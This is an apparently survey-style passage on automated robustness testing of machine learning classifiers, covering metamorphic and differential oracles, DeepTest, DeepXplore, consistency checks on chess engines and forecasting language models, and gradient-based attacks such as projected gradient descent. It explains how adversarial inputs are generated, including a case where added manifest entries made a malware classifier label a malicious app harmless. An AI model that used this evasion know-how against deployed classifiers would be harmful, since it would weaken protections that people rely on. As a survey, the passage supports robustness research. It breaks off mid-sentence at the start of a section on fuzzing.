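# Automated testing of machine learning models for robustness, and the use of defensive input transformations in it

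## What automated testing of a model is, and why it might make the model robust

A machine learning model is a program that learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Automated testing uses another program to search for inputs on which the model fails, so that nobody has to write or label each test by hand. *Machine Learning Testing* (Zhang, Harman and colleagues, 2019) defines testing broadly, as any activity that aims to reveal differences between how a learned system behaves and how it should behave. This section is about one such difference, a lack of robustness. A robust model keeps giving correct outputs when its inputs change in ways that should not matter. For instance, if it can read a road sign at noon, it can also read the sign in the shade.

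The word "testing" can mislead because two research communities use it differently. *Software Testing for Machine Learning* (Marijan and Gotlieb, 2022) points out that machine learning researchers test a model to estimate its accuracy, while software testers examine a system for a wider range of qualities and look for faults that may cause it to fail. A model with high estimated accuracy can still have many such faults.

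### Why a good accuracy score leaves failures unseen

The simplest case is a classifier, a function *f* that takes an input *x* and returns a label *f(x)* from a fixed list. For a photograph, *x* is the grid of pixel values. A neural network uses these values to compute one number per class, and the class with the largest number becomes the label. If *y* is the correct label, the model errs on *x* when *f(x)* differs from *y*.

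Developers usually estimate how often that happens by setting aside some of their data as a held-out test set. They train the model on the rest and report its accuracy, the share of held-out inputs it labels correctly. *Testing machine learning based systems* (Riccio, Jahangirova and colleagues, 2020) describes this as the ordinary way to evaluate a model. The method is good at detecting a model that has merely memorised its training examples.

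Testing on held-out data does not guard against conditions that the data lack. The training and test sets come from the same source, so a condition that is rare in one is rare in the other. The German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB), a public collection of sign photographs that researchers in this field often use, has 12,630 test images. If a condition such as low sun behind a dirty sign appears in one photograph in 10,000, the test set will contain 1.3 such photographs on average, and there is a 28% chance that it will contain none. A model that failed on every such photograph would lose about a hundredth of a percentage point of accuracy, which nobody would notice. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) describes a crash in which a Tesla on autopilot hit a trailer that its software had not recognised. The trailer was white against a bright sky and rode high, and according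 to the paper, the company's test set had contained no such case.

Conditions on the road can also differ greatly from those in the data. One experiment in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) separated the dark photographs in the ten largest GTSRB classes from the bright ones. Ordinary classifiers reached only about 50% test accuracy under the change in brightness.

### Natural and adversarial changes, and two ways of scoring them

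Researchers use the term "natural corruptions" for changes that happen without anyone intending harm, such as blur, darkness, dirt and faulty video transmission. *CURE-TSR* (2017) compared older sign-recognition methods and found that video coding errors at the mildest level cut the accuracy of every method by at least 30%, and severe blur cut it by at least 27%.

An adversarial example, by contrast, is an input that someone has deliberately changed to make the model err. The change is often too small to see. Researchers usually write the changed input as *x + δ* and limit the size of *δ*. One common limit, on the L∞ norm, allows every pixel to change by up to a threshold *ε*. A limit on the L0 norm instead restricts how many pixels can change, but not by how much.

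A tester can turn such changes into a robustness score in two ways, and the same model can look excellent on one and hopeless on the other. Arif, Botoeva and Hartung (2026), in *TestifAI*, measure the average case. They fix one change *t* at one severity, apply it to all *n* test inputs, and count the share that the model still labels correctly:

$$r_t = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\left[f(t(x_i)) = y_i\right]$$

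Here **1**[…] is 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Averaging *r* over many changes and severities gives an overall figure.

Berghoff, Bielik and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness testing of AI systems*, measure the worst case. They take a whole family *T* of changes, such as all rotations up to 15 degrees, and count an input as robust only if the model labels it correctly under every member of the family:

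$$R_T = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\min_{t \in T}\mathbf{1}\left[f(t(x_i)) = y_i\right]$$

Both scores exclude any input that the model gets wrong to begin with. They can differ widely. Suppose a model misreads each sign at exactly one of the 31 whole-degree angles from −15 to +15. Its average score over those angles is 30/31, or 97%, but its worst-case score is zero because every sign has an angle at which the model misreads it. The average is the better measure for weather and worn cameras, whose effects aren't chosen to cause errors, while the worst case is the better measure for an attacker, who can choose the angle. Testing can overestimate the worst-case score but not underestimate it, since the search may miss the one angle that causes the error.

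Berghoff and colleagues trained two networks on GTSRB. Both scored 93.9% or more for rotation, Gaussian noise, brightness and hue. Under small L∞ changes to the pixels, the network with 97.4% accuracy was robust on about half the inputs, and the network with 99.0% accuracy on virtually none. High accuracy therefore did not ensure worst-case robustness. The result at most suggests a trade-off between the two, because the comparison covered only two networks, which used different image resolutions.

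### The testing loop, on a traffic-sign classifier

Consider a classifier trained on the 39,209 training photographs of GTSRB to sort traffic signs into 43 classes. To find out where it fails, a tester repeats these steps.

1. Choose seed inputs. These are existing photographs from which the search starts, for example 1,000 signs that the classifier labels correctly, a stop sign among them.
2. Generate variants. A program, the test generator, darkens each photograph, blurs it, tilts it or pastes a sticker onto the sign.
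3. Run the classifier on every variant and record the label.
4. Apply a test oracle, which is any procedure that decides whether an output is wrong. Here it can be the rule that a slightly darker photograph keeps its label (a metamorphic relation, in the language of software testing). If the darkened stop sign comes back as "no entry", the oracle reports a failure.
5. Check the reported failures. Some variants will be so dark that no driver could read them, and the tester discards those.
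6. Retrain the classifier with the confirmed failures, correctly labelled, among its training data.
7. Test again, on new seeds as well as the old ones, and repeat the ordinary accuracy test, since a repair can break something that used to work.

Many tools add feedback to this loop. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) describes a version in which a coverage criterion determines which seeds to change next and how. The criterion is a number meant to measure how much of the model's possible behaviour the tests have exercised. The loop stops when coverage reaches a set level or the computing budget runs out.

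Testing has to be automated because the number of variants grows so fast. Arif and colleagues give each kind of change six levels of severity, counting "none" as a level. Three kinds of change then make 6³ = 216 combinations, and testing them all on every GTSRB test image takes 2.7 million runs of the model. A fourth kind raises that to 16 million. Testing the changes one at a time would take far fewer runs, but it misses failures. Berghoff and colleagues report worst-case scores of 94.7% for shifting the image, 93.0% for rescaling it, and 85.5% for both together. At most 12.3% of the signs failed under either change alone, yet 14.5% failed under the combination, so at least 2.2% failed only when the changes were combined.

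Besides discarding unreadable pictures, the checking step involves interpreting the model's mistakes. Every learned model makes some, and Riccio and colleagues note that a well-built system should catch a wrong prediction before it does harm. A developer therefore learns little from one misread sign, but can learn more from a cluster of them. Berghoff and colleagues inspected the failures of one of their networks and found that it was weak in direct sunlight and at very low brightness, which suggests adding photographs taken in those conditions to the training data.

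Some of the changes that a test generator can make to inputs were first used as defences. A defensive transformation alters an input before it reaches the model, to remove or disrupt an adversarial change. JPEG compression, for example, saves space by discarding fine detail that people barely notice, and it may remove an attacker's faint pattern too. The correct label should stay the same after such a transformation, so a tester might compare the model's labels for a photograph and its compressed copy. If they differ, the tester has found a possible error without needing a human labeller. The compressed copy can also be a test input itself, which is how Arif and colleagues use JPEG compression.

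### Three claims that have to hold

A list of failures does not make a model robust. The case for testing as a route to robustness depends on three claims, and each can be false while the others are true:

- the search finds failures;
- the failures it finds resemble the ones that matter in use;
- repairing them also repairs failures that the search did not find.

There is strong evidence that searches find failures. Pei and colleagues ran their tool on 15 neural networks for tasks that included driving, image recognition and malware detection. It found thousands of errors, averaging about one a second on an ordinary laptop. But a search can find almost no failures if the generator tries only changes that the model already handles. Berghoff and colleagues' networks performed well when the whole image became brighter or darker by the same amount, but were much less robust when some parts became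 brighter and others darker, as happens with reflections and shade on a real sign.

It is harder to tell whether the failures matter. Stickers on traffic signs are common in cities, so the very low scores that Berghoff and colleagues found for stickers are a practical concern. Tiny changes to thousands of pixels are a concern mainly if somebody is attacking the system, and Berghoff and colleagues caution that not every attack is realistic for every use. Generated images may also look unlike anything a camera would record. Marijan and Gotlieb report that images from DeepTest, an early tool for testing driving models, were not realistic enough for real-world systems, and Riccio and colleagues list realistic inputs among the open problems of the field. The problem is difficult partly because no sharp line separates a valid picture of a sign from an invalid one.

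The claim about repair matters most and has the least early support. If retraining corrects only the failures already found, the next search will find others. Pei and colleagues retrained models on inputs their tool generated and gained up to 3% in accuracy over retraining on the same number of random or adversarial inputs. This is encouraging but indirect evidence, because a gain in accuracy does not show how many undiscovered failures were corrected. The networks in the traffic-sign study give some reason for doubt. Their training had included random rotations of up to 15 degrees and mild colour changes, and rotation and uniform colour changes were among the changes they handled best. Berghoff and colleagues think that robustness to a change depends at least partly on how well the training data represent it. If so, training on one kind of change may do little for robustness to another.

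### Testing and formal verification

Formal verification, the main alternative to testing, tries to prove a property of the model mathematically, for example that *f(x + δ) = y* for every *δ* within the cap *ε*. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kroening and colleagues, 2018) explains that a verifier either proves the property or returns a counterexample, though some methods give only approximate or statistical guarantees. A tester looks only for a counterexample. One valid input that the model labels wrongly refutes the property, whether a tester or a verifier finds it.

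An unsuccessful search proves nothing about the inputs that the tester did not try, and there are always far too many inputs to try them all. For example, the smaller of the two traffic-sign networks takes images of 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers in all. If each number can stay the same or move one step up or down, a single photograph has 3 to the power of 3,072 variants, a number with more than 1,400 digits.

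Random sampling allows a weaker, statistical claim. If a share *p* of all variants causes an error, the chance that *n* random draws all miss it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With 3,000 draws and *p* = 0.1%, that chance is about 5%, so a tester who sees no error can be fairly confident that the model fails on less than one variant in a thousand. This conclusion applies only to the kind of variant sampled. It also gives little assurance against an attacker, who needs only one failing input and does not choose inputs at random.

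Testing is still more practical than proof, because proofs are hard to produce. Huang and colleagues note that verification is computationally hard even for simple constraints on inputs and outputs, and that the methods they surveyed either handled only small networks or gave approximate answers. Berghoff and colleagues add that most verification work covers only small pixel changes, and that even a rotation is difficult to express in the form verification requires. They warn that this can create a false sense of security, since a proof about pixel changes does not cover stickers.

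### The size and shape of the field

Most of this research is recent. Zhang and colleagues collected 144 papers on testing machine learning systems up to June 2019, and 85% of them had appeared since 2016. About 120 dealt with supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, and only one with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by acting and receiving rewards. A year later, Riccio and colleagues found 70 studies that met their criteria. Guo and colleagues selected 89 on coverage-guided testing alone, published between late 2017 and April 2025. These counts can't be used to measure the field's growth because each survey had a different scope.

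Automated testing has expanded to a wider range of targets since the early surveys. Much recent work uses fuzzing, a technique from software security in which a program repeatedly generates or alters inputs, runs the target on them, and uses the results to guide the next round. Researchers now fuzz the software libraries and compilers on which models run, as well as complete driving systems, chatbots and agents. Trained models are still the most common target, and wrong predictions are the failure that researchers report most often. A wrong prediction is harder to detect than a library crash, and the lack of a dependable oracle, a way to tell whether an output is correct, still limits the work.

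## Deciding what counts as a failure when there are no labels

A test generator can quickly turn 1,000 photographs into 70,000 variants. If a person needed ten seconds to label each one, the labelling would take about 194 hours, and the next round of testing would need new labels. Testers therefore look for an oracle (a way to judge the model's outputs) that takes less work. The four main options differ in how much work they take and which errors they miss.

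### Four kinds of oracle

The most direct oracle is a person who looks at each variant and gives the correct output. A person can catch any recognisable error, including ones that nobody thought to look for. But human labelling is slow, and it fails on tasks that people cannot judge. Nobody knows the true probability of an election result in 2035, and no grandmaster can reliably correct a chess engine that plays better than any human. Testers of language models sometimes use another model as the judge, but its judgements also need checking.

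A written specification is a rule that every correct output must satisfy and that a program can check. It works well when an answer is easier to check than to find. For example, a tester can check the solution to a system of equations by substituting it back into them. But developers tend to use machine learning for tasks where nobody can write such a rule. Tian, Jana and colleagues (2017), who built the driving-model tester DeepTest, argue that a full specification for a self-driving car would amount to recreating the logic of a human driver.

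Differential testing gives one input to several models built for the same task and treats disagreement as a sign of error. Pei and colleagues' tool DeepXplore works this way. In *Testing and Validating Machine Learning Classifiers by Metamorphic Testing*, Xie, Ho and colleagues (2010) trace the idea to a 1981 proposal for "pseudo-oracles", which compared several implementations of one algorithm. Differential testing requires no labels and almost no knowledge of the task, but it needs at least two models, and a developer may have only one.

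A metamorphic relation specifies how a single model's outputs on related inputs should compare. For example, slightly darkening a photograph should not change the label the model gives it. Someone has to know the task well enough to state the relation, but a program can then apply it to any number of inputs.

### From search programs to classifiers

A common illustration is a program that computes the sine of a number to 1,000 decimal places. *A Formal and Quantifiable Log Analysis Framework for Test Driving of Autonomous Vehicles* points out that a person cannot easily check the result. But sin(*x*) always equals sin(π − *x*), so a tester can run the program on both *x* and π − *x*. If the results differ by more than rounding allows, the program has a fault.

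Chen, Cheung and Yiu introduced the method in *Metamorphic Testing* (1998), using examples from ordinary software. They observed that testers usually ignored a test once it revealed no error, and proposed building new tests from it. One of their examples is a binary search, which finds a number in a sorted list by repeatedly halving the list. Their faulty version skipped an element whenever it moved to the upper half. Given the list 4, 6, 10, 15, 18, 25, 40 and the number 25, it correctly returned position 6. Searches for the neighbours of 25, 18 and 40, should then return positions 5 and 7, but the faulty program finds neither number.

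The method is most useful where no practical oracle exists. Checking that a route through a large road network is the shortest is about as hard as finding it. But if every road runs both ways, the shortest distance from *x* to *y* must equal the distance from *y* to *x*, and a tester can check that with one more run. Metamorphic tests can also expose faults that checking an output against the specification misses. In another of Chen and colleagues' examples, a faulty equation solver returned a correct solution, which would have passed a substitution check. When they swapped two of the equations, which cannot change the solution, the program reported that no solution existed.

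Xie and colleagues applied the method to machine learning. They listed eleven relations that a user would expect a classifier to satisfy. Reordering the columns of the data, for instance, should not change a prediction. They then worked out which relations follow from the mathematics of each algorithm, because only violations of those relations prove that the code has a defect.

Some plausible relations do not hold even when the code is correct. For example, deleting a class that the model did not predict can change the prediction. A nearest-neighbour classifier gives an input the most common label among the *k* most similar training examples. Suppose *k* = 7 and the neighbours are three examples of class A, two of B and two of C, so the prediction is A. If the tester deletes class B, the next two nearest examples replace the two from B. If both belong to C, the prediction changes to C.

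Xie and colleagues tested Weka, a widely used machine learning package, and found no violations of the necessary relations in its nearest-neighbour classifier but several in its naive Bayes classifier. One cause was rounding. Another was a formula that gave some probability to labels absent from the training data, so the program sometimes predicted them.

These were mistakes in code. Robustness testing uses the same technique to look for a different kind of fault, because a network can misread a stop sign at dusk even if its code has no defects. The relation then comes from a fact about the world, such as that dusk does not change a sign's meaning, and a violation means that the network made a wrong prediction.

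### Outputs that must stay and outputs that must change

An invariance relation requires the output to stay the same when the input changes, while a directional relation requires it to change in a known way. Xie and colleagues illustrate both with a program that computes a standard deviation. Shuffling the numbers must leave the result unchanged, and doubling every number must double it. Directional relations also apply to traffic signs. Mirroring a "keep right" sign turns it into a "keep left" sign, so the label must switch. Some directional relations specify only the direction of the change, not its size.

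A tester who uses only invariance relations can approve a useless model. A classifier that returns "keep right" for every image passes all of them, but it fails when the tester mirrors a picture in a way that should change the label. *Metamorphic Evidence as a Runtime Reliability Signal for Small Language Models* describes a subtler case, in which a language model has memorised the answer to a problem. If the tester adds a redundant clause, the model's answer stays the same, as it should. If the tester reverses a comparison that the answer depends on, a model that repeats the memorised answer fails.

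### DeepTest

Tian and colleagues used metamorphic relations to test networks that compute a steering angle from a car's camera images. They chose three models that placed second, third and sixth in a public competition run by the online school Udacity. Rambo merges the outputs of three convolutional networks, the usual type for images. Chauffeur passes features from 100 consecutive images to a network with a form of memory. Epoch is a single convolutional network.

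DeepTest changes images in nine ways. It adds a constant to every pixel to alter brightness, and multiplies every pixel by a constant to alter contrast. Shifting, scaling, shearing and rotating the image imitate a different camera position or a moving object. Blurring mixes each pixel with its neighbours, and a series of Photoshop filters adds fog or rain. Tian and colleagues varied the strength of the simple changes, for example rotating images by 3 to 30 degrees in steps of 3. They also searched for combinations of changes, guided by a coverage criterion.

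The underlying relation is that a car should steer the same way on the same road in different weather. Requiring exactly the same angle would produce a flood of false alarms, because a driver can safely take a bend at slightly different angles. DeepTest therefore accepts the angle on a changed image if

$$(\hat{\theta}_i - \theta_{t,i})^2 \le \lambda \cdot \mathrm{MSE}_{orig}$$

Here $\hat{\theta}_i$ is the human label for the original image *i*, and $\theta_{t,i}$ is the model's angle after change *t*. MSE_orig is the model's mean squared error on the original images, and the tester chooses the multiplier *λ*. Raising *λ* reduces false alarms but hides more errors. Because the rule compares the model's angle with the human label, DeepTest needs labels for the original images but not for the changed ones.

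The tolerance was wide. Chauffeur's mean squared error was 0.06, and Tian and colleagues scaled the steering angles so that 1 stands for 25 degrees. If the error is on that scale, a *λ* of 5 allows a squared deviation of 5 × 0.06 = 0.3, which is a deviation of about 0.55, or nearly 14 degrees.

A second rule dealt with changes that alter the correct steering angle, such as a rotation of 30 degrees. For simple changes, DeepTest counted errors only if the model's average error under a given change and setting stayed within a margin *ε* of its error on the original images. This removes many false alarms but can also remove real failures. If a model steers badly on almost every slightly rotated image, its average error rises and the rule discards the whole group.

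With *λ* = 5 and *ε* = 0.03, Tian and colleagues counted 6,339 erroneous behaviours:

| Change | Chauffeur | Epoch | Rambo | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple changes | 152 | 129 | 49 | 330 |
| Rain | 650 | 64 | 27 | 741 |
| Fog | 201 | 135 | 4,112 | 4,448 |
| Combinations from the guided search | 89 | 65 | 666 | 820 |
| All | 1,092 | 393 | 4,854 | 6,339 |

The total is a poor measure of how many separate faults the models had. Rambo's errors in fog make up 65% of it and may all come from one weakness. The count also depends heavily on the tolerance. With the same *ε*, the simple changes produced 23,391 violations at *λ* = 1 and 3 at *λ* = 10. Tian and colleagues inspected the reported errors and judged 130, about 2%, to be false alarms, though they describe this check as subjective. They did not estimate how many real errors the tolerance had excluded.

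### What a violation proves

Suppose a photograph *x* and its variant *x′* have the same true label *y*, which the tester does not know. If the model gives them different labels, at most one of the two can equal *y*, so at least one is wrong. In symbols,

$$\mathbf{1}[f(x) \ne f(x')] \le \mathbf{1}[f(x) \ne y] + \mathbf{1}[f(x') \ne y]$$

Averaging over all pairs turns the left side into *v*, the share of pairs on which the labels differ. The right side becomes *e + e′*, the error rate on the originals plus the error rate on the variants. Hence

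$$v \le e + e'$$

If the model's predictions disagree on 8% of pairs, its error rates on the originals and the variants sum to at least 8%, so one of them must be at least 4%. The tester can work this out without labels, but can't tell which rate is higher. A small labelled test can settle that. If it shows that the model errs on 1% of the originals, the model must err on at least 7% of the variants.

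The bound can be far too low, because a sign that the model misreads the same way twice passes the test. Let *s* be the share of pairs on which the model gives the same wrong label twice, and *d* the share on which it gives two different wrong labels. Counting the errors in each kind of pair gives an exact equation:

$$e + e' = v + d + 2s$$

With *v* = 8%, *d* = 0 and *s* = 10%, the error rates sum to 28%, but the tester sees only the 8%. If the tester starts from seeds that the model labels correctly, *e*, *d* and *s* are all zero, and *v* is exactly the error rate on the variants. This is the main reason to pay for labelled seeds even when the relation does not require them.

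Similarly, if two numerical outputs should be equal but differ by *D*, at least one of them is off by *D*/2 or more.

### Consistency checks where people cannot judge the answer

The argument still holds when no person could supply the label. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) used it to test models in chess, forecasting and law. In each relation they tested, if the inputs satisfy a condition *P*, the correct outputs must satisfy a condition *Q*. When a model's outputs violate *Q*, at least one of them is wrong.

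Their chess model was Leela Chess Zero, which plays far better than any human and scores each position from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). They tested four relations:

- Rotating or reflecting a board without pawns or castling rights must not change the score.
- Exchanging White's and Black's positions must not change the score of the player to move.
- A forced move, the only legal one, must not change the expected result.
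- The engine's own recommended move should barely change its evaluation.

Leela was consistent most of the time. On 200,000 random boards without pawns, rotations and reflections changed the score by more than 0.25 in 0.6% of cases and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%, or about 180 boards. The other three relations, tested on 400,000 positions from a game database, had failure rates of 0.2% or less at the 0.25 threshold. These failures can be serious. In one position from a master-level game, Leela's recommended move let the opponent force checkmate. Letting the engine search eight times as many positions reduced the failures only by a factor of 3 to 6.6. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters and selects the most promising boards, found up to nine times as many large discrepancies as random sampling.

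For forecasting, they asked GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 about future events and counted "strong" violations, those above 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Relation | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| The probabilities of an event and its opposite sum to 1 | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Rewording a question leaves the probability unchanged | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Quantities such as a 100-metre world record move only one way over time | 42.0% | 16.0% |
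| Conditional probabilities obey Bayes' rule, P(A given B) × P(B) = P(B given A) × P(A) | 68.6% | 58.8% |

Fluri and colleagues scored each relation differently, so the rows are not comparable with one another. For Bayes' rule they took the square root of the gap between the two sides, so a gap of 0.04 reached the threshold, whereas the probabilities of an event and its opposite had to miss a sum of 1 by 0.2. This scoring partly explains GPT-4's high rate on Bayes' rule. Chance variation between runs explained less than a fifth of the strong violations in the rewording test.

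In the first of two legal tasks, a model predicted whether a case involved a human rights violation. Rewording a randomly chosen fact rarely changed its decision, but rewording the fact to which it gave the most weight reversed half of its "no violation" decisions and 7% of its "violation" decisions. In the second task, GPT-3.5-turbo decided whether to grant bail, and the relation was directional, meaning that a worse criminal record must not help the suspect. For 78 of 1,560 suspects, or 5%, the model refused bail but granted it once Fluri and colleagues had made the record worse.

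### Whether consistent models are also more accurate

Later work has mostly followed the forecasting tests. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) replaced the separate scores with a common unit, the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against the model's contradictory probabilities. They counted a violation when the probabilities were at least as inconsistent as giving 50% to an event and 60% to its opposite. On questions from forecasting sites, the probabilities that OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini gave to an event and its opposite were at least this inconsistent in 58% of cases.

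Paleka and colleagues also compared consistency with accuracy, which they measured by the Brier score, the mean squared gap between forecasts and outcomes. Across the tested models, violations of a rule about conditional probabilities correlated with the Brier score at 0.92 on one set of questions and 0.71 on another. For the rule about opposites, the correlation was 0.60 on the first set and −0.36 on the second. Violations of some rules are therefore a much better guide to accuracy than violations of others. The sample of models was small, and the researchers attribute part of the correlation to better models being both more consistent and more accurate.

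Newer models still contradict themselves. In *OptimismBench*, Cho and Koshiyama (2026) asked 16 models for the chance of success and the chance of failure in 60 everyday scenarios, two numbers that should sum to 100. The sum averaged about 110 for GPT-5.4 and about 95 for Claude Opus 4.6, and all 16 models deviated systematically from 100. Cho and Koshiyama call a sum above 100 optimism, though one can't tell from the sum which number is too high. *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (2026) tested three model families and found that larger models often did worse on two logical relations.

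Making a model consistent is easier than making it accurate. A forecaster that answers 50% to every question satisfies seven of Paleka and colleagues' ten relations. Adjusting a model's forecasts to satisfy one relation did not reliably improve its consistency on the others or its accuracy. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025), training a model to forecast reduced its contradictions by 15% overall but made those between forecasts for an event and for its opposite 46% worse.

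In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) improved both consistency and accuracy. They trained a small model to reconcile related forecasts from GPT-5.1 by reading the reasoning behind them. This cut consistency violations by 82 to 90% and improved the Brier score by 9.3%. In the same experiments, a language model without that training removed every violation they measured but made the Brier score 4% worse. A tester can therefore treat violations as evidence of error, but should not take a lack of them as evidence of accuracy.

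### How oracles go wrong

A violated relation proves that the model made an error only if the relation is true. Rotating a chessboard preserves the value of a position only when there are no pawns, because pawns move in one direction. Mirroring reverses the meaning of some traffic signs but not others. Fluri and colleagues used GPT-4 to reword questions and removed the bad ones by hand, but they acknowledge that some of the remaining pairs may describe different events.

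The bound shows how much such mistakes matter. If a share *q* of the pairs do not really have the same label, those pairs can disagree without any error, and the guarantee weakens to

$$e + e' \ge v - q$$

With 8% disagreement and 3% faulty pairs, the error rates sum to at least 5%. If the share of faulty pairs, *q*, is as large as the disagreement rate, *v*, the test doesn't show that the model made any errors. This is a particular problem for good models, because faulty pairs make up a larger share of reported errors as real errors become rarer.

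Differential testing avoids this problem because every model receives the same input, so the correct answer is the same for all of them. If two models disagree on 8% of inputs, their error rates sum to at least 8%. However, differential testing misses errors that the models share. Xie and colleagues cite earlier research on groups of programmers who tend to make the same kinds of mistake, and networks may have a similar problem if they are trained on the same photographs. If the training data contain few signs at dusk, several networks may misread such a sign in the same way, and the tester will see no disagreement. Adding more networks trained on the same data may not help, and a majority vote can even mark the only correct network as faulty.

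## Generating inputs that make the model fail

An oracle is useful only if the tester has inputs on which the model fails, and random changes are a slow way to find them. If one variant in 10,000 causes an error, a random search takes 10,000 runs, on average, to find each failure. Most test generators therefore use the result of each run to choose the next input. They differ in how much access to the model they need and in what they change, which may be pixels, the settings of a transformation, the latent code of an image generator or a whole traffic scenario.

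### Gradient search

A program that has a neural network's weights can calculate how each output would respond to a tiny change in each pixel. The list of these responses is called the gradient. Training uses gradients to adjust the weights, but a gradient-based test generator keeps the weights fixed and uses gradients to adjust the input.

DeepXplore, the differential testing tool by Pei and colleagues, works this way, looking for inputs on which several models disagree. The search has seven steps:

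1. Take an unlabelled seed *x* to which all the models give the same class, *c*.
2. Pick one model at random, *F_j*, as the one to mislead.
3. Pick a neuron *n* that no test has activated yet. A neuron is one of the network's small computing units, and it counts as activated when its output exceeds a threshold.
4. Calculate the gradient of the objective below with respect to *x*.
5. Adjust the gradient so that it describes a permitted kind of change.
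6. Multiply it by a step size and add it to *x*.
7. If *F_j* now gives a different class from the other models, save *x*. Otherwise go back to step 3.

The objective, which the search tries to make as large as possible, is

$$\sum_{k \neq j} F_k(x)[c] \;-\; \lambda_1 F_j(x)[c] \;+\; \lambda_2 f_n(x)$$

Here *F_k(x)[c]* is the probability that model *k* gives to the original class. The sum is large while the other models stay confident in that class, and the second term rises as the chosen model's confidence falls. If three models all start at 0.9 and *λ₁* is 1, the first two terms come to 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.9 = 0.9. If the search then lowers the chosen model's probability to 0.3 and the others' to 0.8, the total rises to 0.8 + 0.8 − 0.3 = 1.3. The last term, *f_n(x)*, is the output of the unused neuron, and Pei and colleagues added it to make the failures more varied. The tester sets the weights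 *λ₁* and *λ₂*.

Without step 5, the search would produce faint noise. Pei and colleagues allowed three kinds of change to images. The first changes the lighting by making every pixel brighter or darker by the same amount. The second alters only one small rectangle, as if something covered part of the lens. The third adds several tiny dark patches that imitate dirt. For Android apps, the search could only add entries to the manifest, the file that lists an app's components and permissions, so the malware kept working. In one case, the classifier labeled a malicious app harmless after the search added several entries, including a permission to make phone calls.

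Pei and colleagues tested three models on each of five datasets, starting from 2,000 seeds each time. They used only the lighting constraint for the image and driving models:

| Dataset | Disagreements, model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 1,073 | 1,968 | 827 |
| ImageNet (general photographs) | 1,969 | 1,976 | 1,996 |
| Udacity (driving images) | 1,720 | 1,866 | 1,930 |
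| PDF files, harmless or malicious | 1,103 | 789 | 1,253 |
| Android apps, harmless or malicious | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |

The model that the search tried to mislead may not be the one that is wrong. Severity is also hard to judge from the numbers, because the lighting constraint fixes the kind of change but not its size. With the best step size for each dataset, finding the first disagreement took between 0.16 seconds (PDF files) and 7.65 seconds (Android apps) on a laptop with a graphics card.

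In three runs on MNIST, switching on the neuron term reduced the number of disagreements by 10 to 14% and increased the average distance between a failing image and its seed by 7 to 30%. Pei and colleagues interpreted the greater distance as greater diversity, but images can all move far from their seeds in the same direction.

Finding inputs on which models disagree is harder when the models are nearly identical. Pei and colleagues compared a small digit classifier with copies trained on slightly different data. When the training sets differed by 10,000 of the 60,000 images, the search took 257 steps on average. When they differed by a single image, it found no such input within 1,000 steps.

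The accuracy gain of up to 3% from retraining, mentioned earlier, comes from three small MNIST networks. Pei and colleagues added 100 generated images to the 60,000 in the training set, labelled them by majority vote among the models, and trained for five more rounds. Accuracy improved by 1 to 3% more than with the same number of random or adversarial images. But the networks scored between 98.3% and 99.0% on the ordinary test set, so they could gain less than two points. Unless they started this experiment with lower accuracy, an advantage of 3 points would mean that the other two methods reduced accuracy. The result is therefore weak evidence that retraining on DeepXplore's images makes a model more accurate.

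The generated images can also help find bad training data. In another experiment, Pei and colleagues relabelled 30% of the nines in a training set as ones. They then generated images that a network trained on the correct labels classified as nine and a network trained on the altered labels classified as one. Searching for the training images most similar to these identified 95.6% of the mislabelled images.

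### Projected gradient descent

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is a standard attack that needs only one model but also needs the correct label, *y*. It tries to maximise the loss *L*, the quantity that training minimises, which grows as the model gives less probability to the correct class. It starts at a random point near the seed and repeats the step

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi\left(x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(f(x_t), y)\right)\right)$$

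The sign function keeps only the direction of the gradient for each pixel value, so each value moves up or down by the full step *α*. If a value is then more than *ε* from the original, the projection Π moves it back to the nearest allowed value. For example, if *ε* is 8, a pixel value that starts at 100 stays between 92 and 108 however many steps the search takes. The single-step version is called the fast gradient sign method.

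Changes too small to see can cause errors because an image has so many values. For a small change *δ*, the loss rises by roughly the sum of *gᵢδᵢ*, where *gᵢ* is the gradient for value *i*. If no value may move by more than *α*, the largest rise is *α* times the sum of the |*gᵢ*|, which comes from moving every value by *α* in the direction of its gradient's sign. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values. If the average |*gᵢ*| is 0.05 and *α* is 0.01, each value adds only about 0.0005 to the loss, but together they add about 1.5. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the correct class's probability, so this rise can lower that probability from nearly 100% to about 20%.

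PGD and DeepXplore use different limits on how an input can change to keep its correct label the same. PGD allows any pattern of change but keeps it small, which suits testing worst-case robustness against an attacker. DeepXplore allows large, visible changes, but only of a chosen kind, so it suits finding failures caused by difficult lighting or a dirty lens.

Both methods need the model's weights, or at least its gradients. Each step requires one prediction and one gradient calculation. Pei and colleagues reported that the two together took about 120 milliseconds for a large image classifier on a 2017 graphics card, so 20 steps took about 2.4 seconds per image. By comparison, training the same network could take seven days.

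The main weakness of gradient search is that it is local. It climbs from the seed and can get stuck where every small step makes the objective worse, even if the model fails on inputs further away. It can also find the same failure many times. Pei and colleagues warn that tiny changes to a failing image can create many more failing images with the same cause.

### Fuzzing

Instead of making one climb from each seed, a fuzzer keeps a growing queue of inputs to alter. TensorFuzz and DeepHunter apply this method to neural networks. Zhang and Sui (2026), in *Tensor-Based Batch Fuzzing with Adaptive Perturbation Scaling for Deep Neural Networks*, describe the loop on which both are based:

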